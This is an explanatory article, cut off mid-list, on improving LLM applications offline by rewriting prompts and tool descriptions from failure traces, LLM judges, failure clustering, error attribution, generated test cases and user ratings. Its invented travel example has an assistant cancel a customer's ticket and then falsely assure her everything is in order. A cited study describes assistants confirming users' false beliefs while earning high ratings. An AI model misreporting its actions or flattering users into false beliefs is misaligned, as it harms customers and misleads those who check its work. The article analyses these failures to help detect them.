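# Offline optimisation of LLM prompts and tool descriptions from failure traces and user feedback

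## What is being optimised, and from which records?

Offline prompt optimisation improves an application built on a large language model (LLM) without changing the model. Developers collect conversations that went wrong, rewrite the instructions and tool descriptions the model reads, test the rewrites on recorded or constructed cases, and release the version that scores best. A second LLM often does the rewriting. The method is called "offline" because developers test and choose a new version before any customer uses it.

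The method suits companies that build on somebody else's model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) covers 20 teams whose language-model applications were in use or on trial during 2025. Seventeen relied on closed models, whose weights the vendor does not release, and 14 used a model without training it further.

### The parts of an application

A language model computes a continuation of the text it is given, using a large collection of numbers, called weights, that its maker sets by training. The *task model* is the one that serves an application's users. Prompt optimisation leaves its weights unchanged.

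Each time the application calls the task model, it sends all the text that should influence the answer. Part of that text is the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* uses "developer prompt" for much the same thing. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service systems, contains a realistic example for an airline. The assistant must list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. It must refuse requests that break the airline's policy, and it may transfer a customer to a human only when it cannot handle the request with the actions available to it. The text also includes the current date and time. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which has a similar airline policy, supplies that policy to the model as its system prompt.

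Instructions alone don't let the model move a passenger to another flight, so the developer also provides tools, which are functions in the company's own software that the model can ask to use. Each tool has a name, a *tool description* in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters the tool accepts and their types. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the exchange as follows. The application sends the tool definitions along with the user's message. If a tool seems useful, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and values for its parameters. The developer's system, not the model, then runs the code and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply. People in the field usually call a model that uses tools this way an *agent*.

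Before a model first calls a tool, its only information about that tool is the text of the definition. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows how the definitions and the developer's system prompt are combined into a single prompt, and advises developers that detailed descriptions are "by far the most important factor in tool performance". This is a vendor's advice, given without a measurement, but Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a concrete case. When the company launched web search for Claude, the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Engineers corrected this by improving the tool's description.

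The remaining part is the log of traces. A *trace* is the ordered record of one interaction, including the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls, and the results or errors that came back. Some developers also attach evaluation results. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a Netflix study of automatic tool rewriting, attaches one to every trace so that the program reading the traces can tell good runs from bad ones.

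### A travel assistant and one bad trace

Consider an invented travel company whose assistant has three tools.

| Tool | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| search_flights | Finds flights between two airports on a given date. | origin, destination, date |
| change_booking | Use when a customer's plans have changed and the booking needs an update. | booking number, new flight |
| refund_booking | Use when a customer can no longer take a flight and wants money back. | booking number, reason |

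A customer has a £210 ticket to Lisbon for Tuesday. She writes that her meeting has moved and she can no longer fly on Tuesday, and asks to go on Thursday instead and get back any difference in the fare. The task model calls search_flights, which returns a Thursday flight at £170. The model then calls refund_booking, giving the reason as "customer cannot travel Tuesday". The tool cancels the ticket and confirms that £210 will reach her card within five days. The model tells her that everything is in order, that there is a flight on Thursday morning and that her refund is on its way. She clicks the thumbs-up button and closes the window, thinking she has a seat on Thursday and will get £40 back, when in fact she has no seat on either day.

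Every call in the trace was valid and every tool worked correctly, so nothing looks like an error. The fault is in the tool descriptions in the table. Her message fits both change_booking ("plans have changed") and refund_booking ("can no longer take a flight and wants money back"), and neither description mentions that a refund cancels the whole ticket or that a change returns the fare difference automatically. Anthropic warns that agents can get confused about which tool to use when tools have overlapping functions or a vague purpose.

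*τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of the suite mentioned above, includes an airline setting that closely resembles the example. It has 300 invented flights between 20 American cities, and an agent must handle bookings, changes, cancellations and refunds under a fairly intricate policy. Researchers have since run many of their experiments on the benchmark and its successors.

### The loop, once round

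The travel company stores every trace. To find failures, it can ask staff to read a sample, look at complaints, or have an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades outputs against written criteria) read every trace. Suppose the company checks the traces against its bookings database and finds forty customers who asked for a new date and ended the day without a ticket. Their cities, dates and phrasing differ, but the traces share a *failure mode* in which the model requested a refund when the customer wanted a change.

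An *optimiser* then drafts *prompt variants* from the failed traces and the current text. The optimiser is usually a second language model together with a procedure for choosing among its suggestions. One variant might reword the description of refund_booking to state that the tool cancels the entire booking and is wrong for anyone who still wants to travel. Another might leave the tools unchanged and add a rule like the airline's to the system prompt, requiring the assistant to describe any cancellation and wait for the user to say yes.

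The developer then runs each variant with the same task model on a set of test cases, against a copy of the booking system. The set needs ordinary refund requests as well as the forty failures, because a warning on the refund tool could stop the model from paying customers who are entitled to refunds. The final comparison should use a *held-out set* of cases that neither the optimiser nor the selection step has used. The company releases the winning variant, and its traces go into the log.

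Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells much of this as a service. According to the documentation page *Recommendations*, the developer must supply the current prompt or tool descriptions, a set of traces, and one evaluator to act "as the reward signal". The developer can restrict the traces to, for example, sessions with a goal success rate below 0.5. AWS returns a new system prompt or new tool descriptions, and warns that a language model wrote them and that somebody should review and test them. The developer can store the new text with the model's identifier as a numbered snapshot. According to AWS's *How it works*, the developer can then swap the snapshot into the running application without releasing new code.

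Other versions differ in who decides when to stop. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial on summarising pharmaceutical filings, repeats the cycle until a combined score passes a threshold such as 0.8, or until ten attempts have failed and an engineer has to step in. *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (LithosAI, 2026) presents a prototype that samples recent requests, freezes them together with the grading criteria so that all candidates get the same test, and leaves the release decision to a person.

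Optimisation usually has to be repeated. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026), AWS says this is because quality "degrades quietly" as models and users' habits change. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, the task model in the main Netflix experiment, on 14 January 2027, and developers who tuned their wording to it will have to retest it on a replacement. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade had broken their prompts.

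### Why developers change the text

In retraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, using examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards for good behaviour (reinforcement learning) that the developer supplies. OpenAI's tutorial also uses "retraining" for an agent, although only the agent's prompt changes. Of the 20 teams in the study by Pan and colleagues, five used supervised fine-tuning and one used reinforcement learning. Teams complained that both methods took a lot of work and had to be repeated whenever the underlying model changed. Some vendors are also withdrawing the option. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job there.

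Rewriting text is cheap by comparison. In the Netflix study, the optimiser cost between $1.93 and $10.69 for each of three customer-service domains, excluding the runs that produced the traces and tested the result. LithosAI reports that a session costs a few hundred dollars and takes some hours. A changed prompt is also easy to inspect and undo. A manager at the travel company can read the new sentence about refunds and, if they object to it, restore the old one the same afternoon, but they couldn't review several billion altered model weights this way.

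The other alternative is a live experiment such as an A/B test, in which the developer splits real traffic between two versions and compares the outcomes. This shows how real customers respond to the new version, which recorded conversations cannot. However, some customers get the worse version, and with the travel assistant that means some end up without tickets. AWS recommends running offline tests first, then an A/B test on the candidate that passes them.

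Practice in 2025 lagged behind this. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no curated set of test cases and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. In the survey that accompanied the interviews, 9% of 53 deployed systems used an automatic prompt optimiser, while 79% used prompts that developers wrote by hand, often with some help from a language model. The survey probably over-represents the researchers' own contacts, and the figures may well have changed since.

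### What better wording cannot repair

Rewriting a tool description cannot give the travel assistant a tool it lacks. If it has no tool for adding a suitcase, the best a prompt can do is have the model say so and pass the customer to a colleague. Similarly, a prompt can explain how to calculate the fare on a ticket with four legs, but a model that cannot do the calculation reliably will keep making mistakes.

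The tools' output is a less obvious limit. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a telephone company's tool that reports how much data a customer has used and how much the plan allows, so the agent must work out whether any is left. A few lines of code could make the tool return the remainder, whereas a new description would still leave the model to do the subtraction.

Their measurements support this. When the optimiser could edit both descriptions and code, the share of completed telecom tasks rose from 29.5% to 36.75%, a statistically significant gain. When it could edit only descriptions, the share reached 31.17%, which was not a significant change. On airline tasks, the full version raised completion from 52.17% to 59.17%, while the descriptions-only version lowered it to 51.33%, but neither change was significant. The comparison is imperfect because the descriptions-only run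 also left the traces out of the optimiser's opening instructions and provided them only as files. LithosAI similarly reports that, in a single search on a software-repair benchmark, changing only prompts or only tools brought no improvement, and the gains came from combining several models. Before using an optimiser, it would help a developer to sort the failures into those that better wording could have prevented and those that need code.

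### Outcome, metric and reaction

We have not yet defined "scores best". The *target outcome* is what the developer wants to achieve. For the customer in the example, it is a seat on Thursday and £40 back.

In a benchmark, researchers can check this almost directly because they have written down the right answer. The airline task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives credit only if the agent leaves the reservations database in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced and tells the customer every required fact. The invented trace would score zero. An LLM judge also records whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but that grade does not count towards the score, so an agent could break a rule on the way to the right booking without losing credit.

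Live traffic isn't labelled with correct answers, and developers may discover mistakes late. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance application whose developers learn of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Developers therefore use a *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in for the target outcome. This might be the share of conversations without a tool error, in which case the bad trace would count as a success. It might instead be a judge's verdict on whether the assistant dealt with the request. The bad trace would then pass or fail depending on how carefully the judge compared the customer's words with the refund call. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who evaluate LLM products, cites earlier evidence that practitioners confuse quality criteria with metrics, and describes teams working to separate the two.

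A *user reaction* is anything a user does that somebody interprets as approval or disapproval, such as a thumbs-up, a rephrased question or an abandoned chat. It is evidence about the outcome, but the user may not yet know the outcome when they react. A reaction becomes a proxy metric once a developer starts counting it. For example, OpenAI's tutorial suggests that developers can stop improving a prompt when more than 80% of its outputs receive positive feedback. Optimisation can raise a proxy while the target outcome stalls or falls, which is known as a Goodhart failure. The Lisbon customer clicked thumbs-up, so an optimiser using only clicks would count her conversation as a success, not as evidence that the description of refund_booking needs changing.

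## How are failed interactions found, grouped and turned into test cases?

The travel company found its forty lost tickets by comparing the traces with its bookings database. Neither the error log nor the feedback button would have revealed the Lisbon customer's case, because no tool had reported an error and she had clicked thumbs-up. An optimiser can only work on failures that somebody has detected, and every detection method misses some.

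### What each detector misses

Tool errors are the easiest signal to collect because the application already records them. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark of faults in running agents, includes unreachable and slow tools, corrupted responses and conversations too long for the model to take in. But a valid call to the wrong tool raises no error. For components that fail silently, STRACE, the method in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), falls back on sorting traces by the final outcome of the task and the sequence of components each run passed through. This still requires a way to judge the outcome.

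Developers can write checks, such as a rule that anyone who asked for a new date should have a ticket by the end of the day. These checks work well, but only for mistakes the developers foresaw. An LLM judge can catch unforeseen mistakes, but it can also judge wrongly. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools to look up evidence, and sorts their errors into missing tool calls, wrong tools, misread results and bad reasoning from correct evidence.

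Some of the failures that these methods flag are not the agent's fault, and an optimiser that acts on them may rewrite a prompt that was fine. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that store notes from past conversations and use them to answer later questions. Its annotators reviewed wrong answers and collected 160 real system failures. They set aside 67 cases with a faulty question or reference answer and three that the LLM judge had wrongly failed, so about 30% of the 230 cases were false alarms. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) likewise dropped 12 of 100 failed tool-use runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out faults in the evaluator and the environment before they blame the agent.

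The remaining method is to have people read a random sample of conversations, whatever their outcome. This gives a fair estimate of how common each failure is, provided the readers recognise it, but it takes a lot of reading. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of all conversations, and needs to read about 300 to raise that chance to 95%.

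Omissions are hard to spot even then, because the trace contains no wrong step. *Insights Generator* (2026) is a system in which LLM agents search large collections of traces. To find an omission, an agent predicts the text that the missing step would have produced, searches for that text, and compares the traces that have it with those that don't. The travel company could search for "your new flight is confirmed" and then read the date-change conversations in which it never appears.

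### Complaints rank failures in the wrong order

Complaints are a poor guide to which failure is most common, though they are easy to collect and many teams start with them. Suppose the travel assistant has 100,000 conversations. In 4% of them it books the wrong date and nobody notices, and in 1% it refuses a refund that the customer is owed. Customers have little reason to complain about a mistake they haven't noticed, so only 0.5% of the wrong-date conversations get a thumbs-down, compared with 20% of the refused refunds.

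| Failure mode | Conversations | Share with a thumbs-down | Thumbs-down clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, unnoticed | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 |
| Refund wrongly refused | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In this example, wrong dates are four times as common as refused refunds, but a team that ranks failures by complaints will conclude that refused refunds are ten times as common as wrong dates. The expected number of complaints about a failure is the number of conversations multiplied by the failure's frequency and its complaint rate. The complaint rate for refused refunds is 40 times that for wrong dates, which outweighs the difference in frequency. More traffic doesn't correct the ranking, since a million conversations would produce 200 complaints about wrong dates and 2,000 about refused refunds.

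A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about 20 wrong dates and five refused refunds, which is usually enough to tell which failure is more common. Only about one of those 25 customers would have clicked thumbs-down. The company should also consider how much harm each failure does, because a missed flight may matter more than a disputed refund. Complaints are still a good source of examples, and 200 refund traces are plenty to work from.

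### Grouping by similarity

Grouping failed traces shows developers which problems recur and lets the optimiser process fewer examples of the same failure. STRACE, for instance, passes on only a few traces from each group.

One common approach is to cluster summaries. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, used a simple version of it:

1. A language model (GPT-4o mini) described what had gone wrong in each of 700 failed conversations. The prompt listed no failure types, so as not to suggest any.
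2. Software converted each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The study used TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives less weight to the common ones. Many other projects use embeddings, vectors from a neural network that can place "cancelled" close to "called off".
3. A clustering algorithm called k-means divided the vectors into 16 groups.
4. The language model named each group from its most central descriptions. The researchers banned generic words such as "verification" and "communicate" from the names.

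K-means requires the developer to choose the number of groups. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves isolated failures ungrouped.

Both methods can misgroup failures because similar descriptions need not have the same cause. The lost tickets might be split by city, while a refund caused by a vague tool description might be grouped with one caused by a server fault. *ProbeLLM* warns that a cluster can mix several mechanisms or reflect a coincidence. *The Collaboration Tax* uses 16 groups because that was the smallest number at which one type of task dominated each group. That criterion probably sorts failures by subject at least as much as by cause.

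*ProbeAgent* (2026) adds three safeguards when grouping failures. It first subtracts the average vector from the vector of each failure description, which removes what the descriptions share only because they all describe failing agents. An LLM then compares failures in pairs to judge whether they have the same mechanism, and the program splits groups whose failures have different mechanisms. Finally, an LLM writes a description of each group, and the program checks that it isn't too broad by testing whether it also fits the most similar failures outside the group.

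### Grouping with a failure memory

The alternative is to have a language model file the failures one by one. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, do this in Forge, an optimiser that rewrites prompts and generates new training cases while the task model's weights stay fixed. For each failed run, the filing model reads the task, the trace, any feedback, and a catalogue with the names and descriptions of the existing failure modes. It then has three options:

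- assign the run to an existing mode;
- create a new mode with a short name and a general description;
- refine the name or description of an existing mode and add the run to it.

Forge's instructions are to group failures by mechanism, not by topic or wording, and to prefer an existing failure mode where one fits. The resulting catalogue, which Forge calls its failure memory, keeps the failed runs behind each entry so that later steps can refer back to them.

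Yuan and Qian illustrate this with two failures from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In the first, the agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, but it followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. In the second, it had to accept all pending Venmo requests from roommates and coworkers, but it accepted only two of ten for the same reason. Forge grouped both under "incomplete paginated search", in which the agent takes the default page for the complete list. Clustering by wording could easily have separated them, since they involve different apps and actions.

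A possible disadvantage of Forge is that the same failures in a different order might produce a different catalogue, because it processes failures in sequence and each decision depends on the modes that earlier failures created. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) also uses an LLM agent to group failed production traces, but it then retrains the model's weights instead of editing a prompt.

### Checking the groups

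A plausible name is no proof that a group is real. The basic test is to have two people sort the same sample of traces without seeing each other's answers, and measure how far they agree. Because some agreement happens by chance, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages and the study's fixed inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether a model's answer was wrong, with a kappa of 0.932 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed only 50.7% of the time on whether each wrong answer belonged to one particular failure category. Chance alone would have given 45.7%, so kappa was about 0.09. A team's breakdown of failures by category can therefore be nearly worthless even when its failure count is reliable.

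Clear definitions help annotators label failures consistently. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) builds a taxonomy from published papers and GitHub reports. Initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because borderline cases were ambiguous. On the full data, agreement between a human and an LLM on the name of the failure was 0.72 for the papers and 0.81 for the GitHub reports. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two three-person panels applied 18 yes-or-no failure definitions to 182 failed runs, and agreement between the panels was 0.66. After 14 rounds of tuning, an LLM judge's agreement with the human labels reached 0.51.

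Other teams compare models' labels with each other, which is cheaper than comparing them with human labels but is a weaker check. Agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on failure modes ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks in *BenchTrace* (2026), and a human expert settled the conflicts. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), four LLMs label a few traces, and if their average kappa is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again. Models can agree because they share a mistake, so some human labels are still necessary.

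Failure labels that are too unreliable for interpreting single traces may still be good enough for comparing overall error patterns. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used rules to label traces with seven failure modes, then compared these labels with the majority view of three LLMs. For the five modes that the LLMs could recognise, the labels matched in 77% of cases. The paper used the rule-based labels only to compare overall error patterns, not to interpret individual runs.

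Developers should also check that the groups are stable by repeating the procedure with another random seed or with the traces in a different order. A simple measure is the share of pairs grouped together in the first run that stay together in the second. The forty lost tickets form 780 pairs. If a second run divides them into groups of 25 and 15, 405 pairs (52%) remain together. Developers should then read both groups, because the split may reflect two different causes or just an incidental difference, such as one group involving flights to Lisbon.

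Published taxonomies can save some of this work. According to *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), MAST (2025) covers failures of design, coordination and verification. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of failed runs with 18 error modes, from perception to coordination. Such categories are useful for comparing systems, but the travel company could not work out which sentence to change from a label like "tool invocation error". For that it needs categories from its own traces. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes a manual method in which categories are drafted from a pilot sample, then two people label every case independently and revise the categories as they go.

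### Locating the decisive error

Attribution means finding the step or component that caused a failure. Most researchers look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the Lisbon trace, the decisive error is the call to refund_booking, which caused the error in the final message.

*DeFA* gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12 one agent retrieved a ranking. At step 16 another agent compared the lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the system reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA first identifies which earlier results each step used, then marks suspicious steps and traces each error to its source and to the later steps it affected. Since the retrieved ranking was correct, DeFA attributed the failure to the faulty comparison at step 16, as the human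 annotators had.

Researchers often test such methods on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on identifying that step.

| Test | Method | Exact step or operation correct |
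|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short traces (about 9 steps) | Five commercial models (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long traces (about 29 steps) | The same models | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all traces | DeFA with three models | 49–53% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | DeFA with three models | 76–80% |
| MemTraceBench, 160 memory failures | MemTrace with GPT-5.4, two versions | 38% and 46% |

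The long-trace percentages are consistent with only 28 test cases, so the differences between the five models mean little. A separate method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) got 50.0% of steps right in its own tests. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the marked error in about 70% of cases, which can help a person debug even when the exact step is wrong.

The higher figures for Who&When Pro call for some caution because its errors may well be easier to spot than natural ones. The dataset was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed, which makes the labels reliable. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum. Even on Who&When Pro, DeFA chose the correct error mode in at most 41% of cases.

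Researchers disagree about why scores on Who&When are low. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores to the assumption that only one step can correctly be blamed for each failure. Three experts marked the same 289 runs for the paper and disagreed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

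Zheng and colleagues argue that models contain more information than their answers show. On short traces, Qwen 7B, a small open model, named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activations found it 48% of the time. However, the classifier was trained on labelled failures, and most developers who use closed models can't access the activations.

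In and colleagues suggest ranking steps by how many experts blame them and first fixing the steps that every expert blames. A developer can approximate this by asking one or more models several times which step is at fault. In the Lisbon case, one reader might blame the refund call and another the missing request for confirmation. Both steps can be traced to text the company can edit, but neither is itself the vague description of refund_booking, so the developer still has to find the sentence that caused the faulty step.

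### Does attribution improve the prompt?

*MemTrace* provides the most direct evidence. Failures in memory systems are hard to trace because an error may occur many conversations before anybody sees its effect, for instance when an update overwrites a correct note about a customer's preferences. Deng and colleagues added code to four memory systems to record each operation with its inputs and outputs. The resulting graphs average about 2,260 nodes. MemTrace takes the failed question and the correct answer, finds the past messages most likely to contain the relevant information, and follows that information through the graph to the first operation that lost or damaged it.

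With GPT-5.4, the graph version identified the faulty operation in 38.13% of the 160 cases. A version that searches a text log of the operations identified it in 46.25% and used far fewer tokens. When the model received the whole log at once, cut to fit, it identified the faulty operation in 18.75%. The graph version performed better than the search version on Mem0, a system in which many errors occur early, while notes are being extracted or updated.

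Deng and colleagues then used the graph version to improve Mem0's prompts. An optimiser rewrote only the prompts used by the operation that MemTrace had identified as faulty. After three rounds, Mem0's score on LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory, rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without attribution, the optimiser lowered the score to 44.73%. In the benchmark, MemTrace with GPT-5.4 had identified the right operation in about 59% of the Mem0 cases, so attribution that is often wrong can still be much better than none, at least on this system and with an LLM judge. MemTrace needs the correct answer to each question, which a developer rarely has for live conversations.

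*DeFA* reports a similar benefit. Adding its diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that turns traces into written guidance for agents, raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points.

### From a failure mode to test cases

The recorded failures are the first test cases, but they cover only conditions that have already come up. Simply asking a model for more cases like them tends to produce near-copies with the names changed. The set also needs ordinary refund requests.

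Forge covers both needs by generating four kinds of case from each failure mode. Yuan and Qian give an example from HotPotQA, which tests whether a program can combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The official answer to a question about the actor who played Marty McFly was "Michael Andrew Fox". The program answered "Michael J. Fox", who is the same man, and Forge recorded the failure as "noncanonical answer text". The last column of the table applies the same idea to the lost tickets.

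| Kind | What it tests | Forge's case | Travel equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The fix works elsewhere | Full name of the actor who played Agent J: Willard Carroll Smith II | A meeting has moved to Rome and the customer wants to fly there instead: change |
| Negative | The fix should not apply | Professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson: Whoopi Goldberg | The trip is off and the customer wants her money back: refund |
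| Boundary | One detail reverses the answer | The same clues about Fox, but asking for his professional name: Michael J. Fox | The Lisbon request, except that she will take the train on Thursday: refund |
| Stress | The fix survives distractions | Full name of the musician Prince, among articles on other people called Prince | She wants Thursday's flight and also mentions last year's refund: change |

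The example also shows how a benchmark can create a failure. Most people would accept "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark counted it as a failure, so the optimiser is partly learning which answers the scorer accepts.

A second LLM agent, the verifier, checks whether each new case is valid, with a correct answer and the required format, and whether it matches the failure mode and the kind of case requested. Forge keeps only cases that pass both checks. On the four benchmarks for which Yuan and Qian give counts, it kept 234 of 270 cases. Of the other 36, 11 had missing or malformed output and the verifier rejected 25. The generator and the verifier both ran on GPT-5.5, so the verifier may miss some of the generator's mistakes.

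Forge generates cases when 15 attempts at a better prompt have brought no improvement on a fixed validation set. It adds them to the training set, from which the optimiser learns, but never to the validation set used to choose the winning prompt or the test set used for the final score. Yuan and Qian also checked whether any generated cases duplicated validation or test questions, and found none.

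Forge was compared with the original prompts and three existing optimisers, MIPROv2, ACE and GEPA, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the task model. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original | MIPROv2 | ACE | GEPA | Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (linked facts) | 52.00 | 68.00 | 70.00 | 66.00 | 76.00 |
| HoVer (finding evidence) | 45.00 | 52.00 | 55.00 | 51.00 | 60.00 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.29 | 48.64 | 61.63 | 48.64 | 54.52 |
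| FiNER-139 (financial labels) | 56.00 | 67.00 | 69.00 | 68.00 | 74.00 |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 34.00 | 38.00 | 54.00 | 50.00 | 57.00 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 73.33 | 75.56 | 71.11 | 77.78 | 82.22 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.00 | 90.00 | 83.00 | 90.00 | 89.00 |
| AppWorld (agent tasks) | 66.64 | 67.67 | 74.33 | 71.21 | 84.69 |
| Average | 55.66 | 63.36 | 67.26 | 65.33 | 72.18 |

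Forge came first on six of the eight and gained 16.52 points on average over the original prompts. With a smaller task model, Qwen3-8B, it raised the average from 36.88% to 50.97%. GEPA, the next best, reached 45.59%.

Much of the gain came from choosing the cases well. Prompt search alone averaged 64.17%. Adding cases generated from randomly chosen training examples lowered the average to 62.38%, while basing the cases on failure modes raised it to 68.24%, and using the four kinds raised it to 72.18%. The cases also improved MIPROv2, ACE and GEPA by 2 to 9 points in nine comparisons, and raised scores by 4 to 8 points in three experiments that trained the model's weights. Adding the cases also enlarged the example sets in these experiments, so some of the improvement may come from the number or variety of examples.

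The main comparison used a single random seed, and five of the benchmarks had only 100 test cases each, so Forge's lead over ACE on HotPotQA is six questions. Yuan and Qian gave the optimisers roughly equal numbers of task-model runs, but did not count the extra work Forge does to generate and verify cases.

Benchmarks also score every run, so Forge can measure how common each failure is in its training data. It divides its generation attempts among failure modes in proportion to the number of failed runs in each. If the travel company gave it every failed conversation from the earlier example, 20 attempts in a batch of 25 would target wrong dates and five would target refunds. If the company gave it only the conversations with a thumbs-down, two would target wrong dates and 23 would target refunds.

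## What do users' reactions measure?

A thumbs-down can help a developer find a failed conversation. Many developers count reactions to decide which prompt is better, but this only works if the count tracks the quality of the answers. The count also depends on which users react and what they know at the time.

### Kinds of reaction

Ratings and emoji are explicit reactions because the user presses a button to give a verdict. Researchers usually call all other reactions implicit, even complaints in plain words, because somebody has to infer the verdict from the conversation or from what the user does later.

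| Reaction | Usual interpretation | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or star rating | The answer was good or bad | Anger at the company's policy, or a request for a rating |
| Emoji, such as a heart | The user liked the answer | A friendly tone, or politeness |
| Rephrased request | The answer missed the point | An unclear first request, or a change of mind |
| Correction | The answer contained a mistake | The user is wrong, or has added a new requirement |
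| Thanks | The assistant met the request | Habit, or a false belief that the problem is solved |
| Abandonment | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |
| Return visit | The assistant is useful | The first answer failed, or there is no other way to reach the company |

Abandonment is probably the most ambiguous reaction. A customer who closes the window after asking when check-in opens has most likely got her answer, but one who closes it after asking for a refund may be phoning his bank to dispute the charge. Return visits can also mislead. A company that treats them as a sign of loyalty will count the Lisbon customer as loyal if she comes back on Thursday to ask where her ticket has gone.

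Users can give high ratings to answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. A language model flagged those in which the assistant might be distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming that the authorities were spying on them. The flagged conversations had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways at odds with their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret in the same conversation. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Still, the pattern fits the Lisbon case, in which the customer approved of a result she had misunderstood.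 Meta and OpenAI have both trained model weights on explicit reactions, and a later section describes the consequences.

### Most users don't react

Few people use the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Complaints in the conversation are more common, but most failures don't draw one either. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. The model labelled 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. Often the user just left. In other cases the assistant answered a slightly different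 question and neither side mentioned it, or the user accepted a confident but wrong answer.

The 79% comes from a sample in which 63% of conversations had only one user message, so those users had no chance to complain in a second. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. A language model assigned the labels, and Potts and Sudhof measured its agreement with another model, not with people. They then had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the messages from one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. No user saw the new answers, so this result is weak evidence of how people react to current models.

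Users who complain aren't typical either. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) groups users by how skilfully they work with AI. Among the least fluent, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent, who push back and refine their requests more often. If the travel company learns only from complaints, its prompt will come to suit experienced users, and someone booking a first flight will have little influence on it.

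The group of people who rate can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that as models improve, ratings prompted by basic errors may become rarer, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated sample. A developer comparing this month's ratings with last year's may therefore be comparing different groups of users.

### Feedback in two large chat logs

The most detailed study of implicit feedback comes from New York University. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models. WildChat is closer to ordinary use, because people on the other site are mainly testing the models. Liu and colleagues took five categories of feedback from earlier work, one positive and four negative. The examples here are from the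 travel assistant:

- praise ("great, that's exactly what I needed");
- rephrasing the request ("I mean I want to fly on a different day");
- pointing out a mistake without a correction ("that's wrong");
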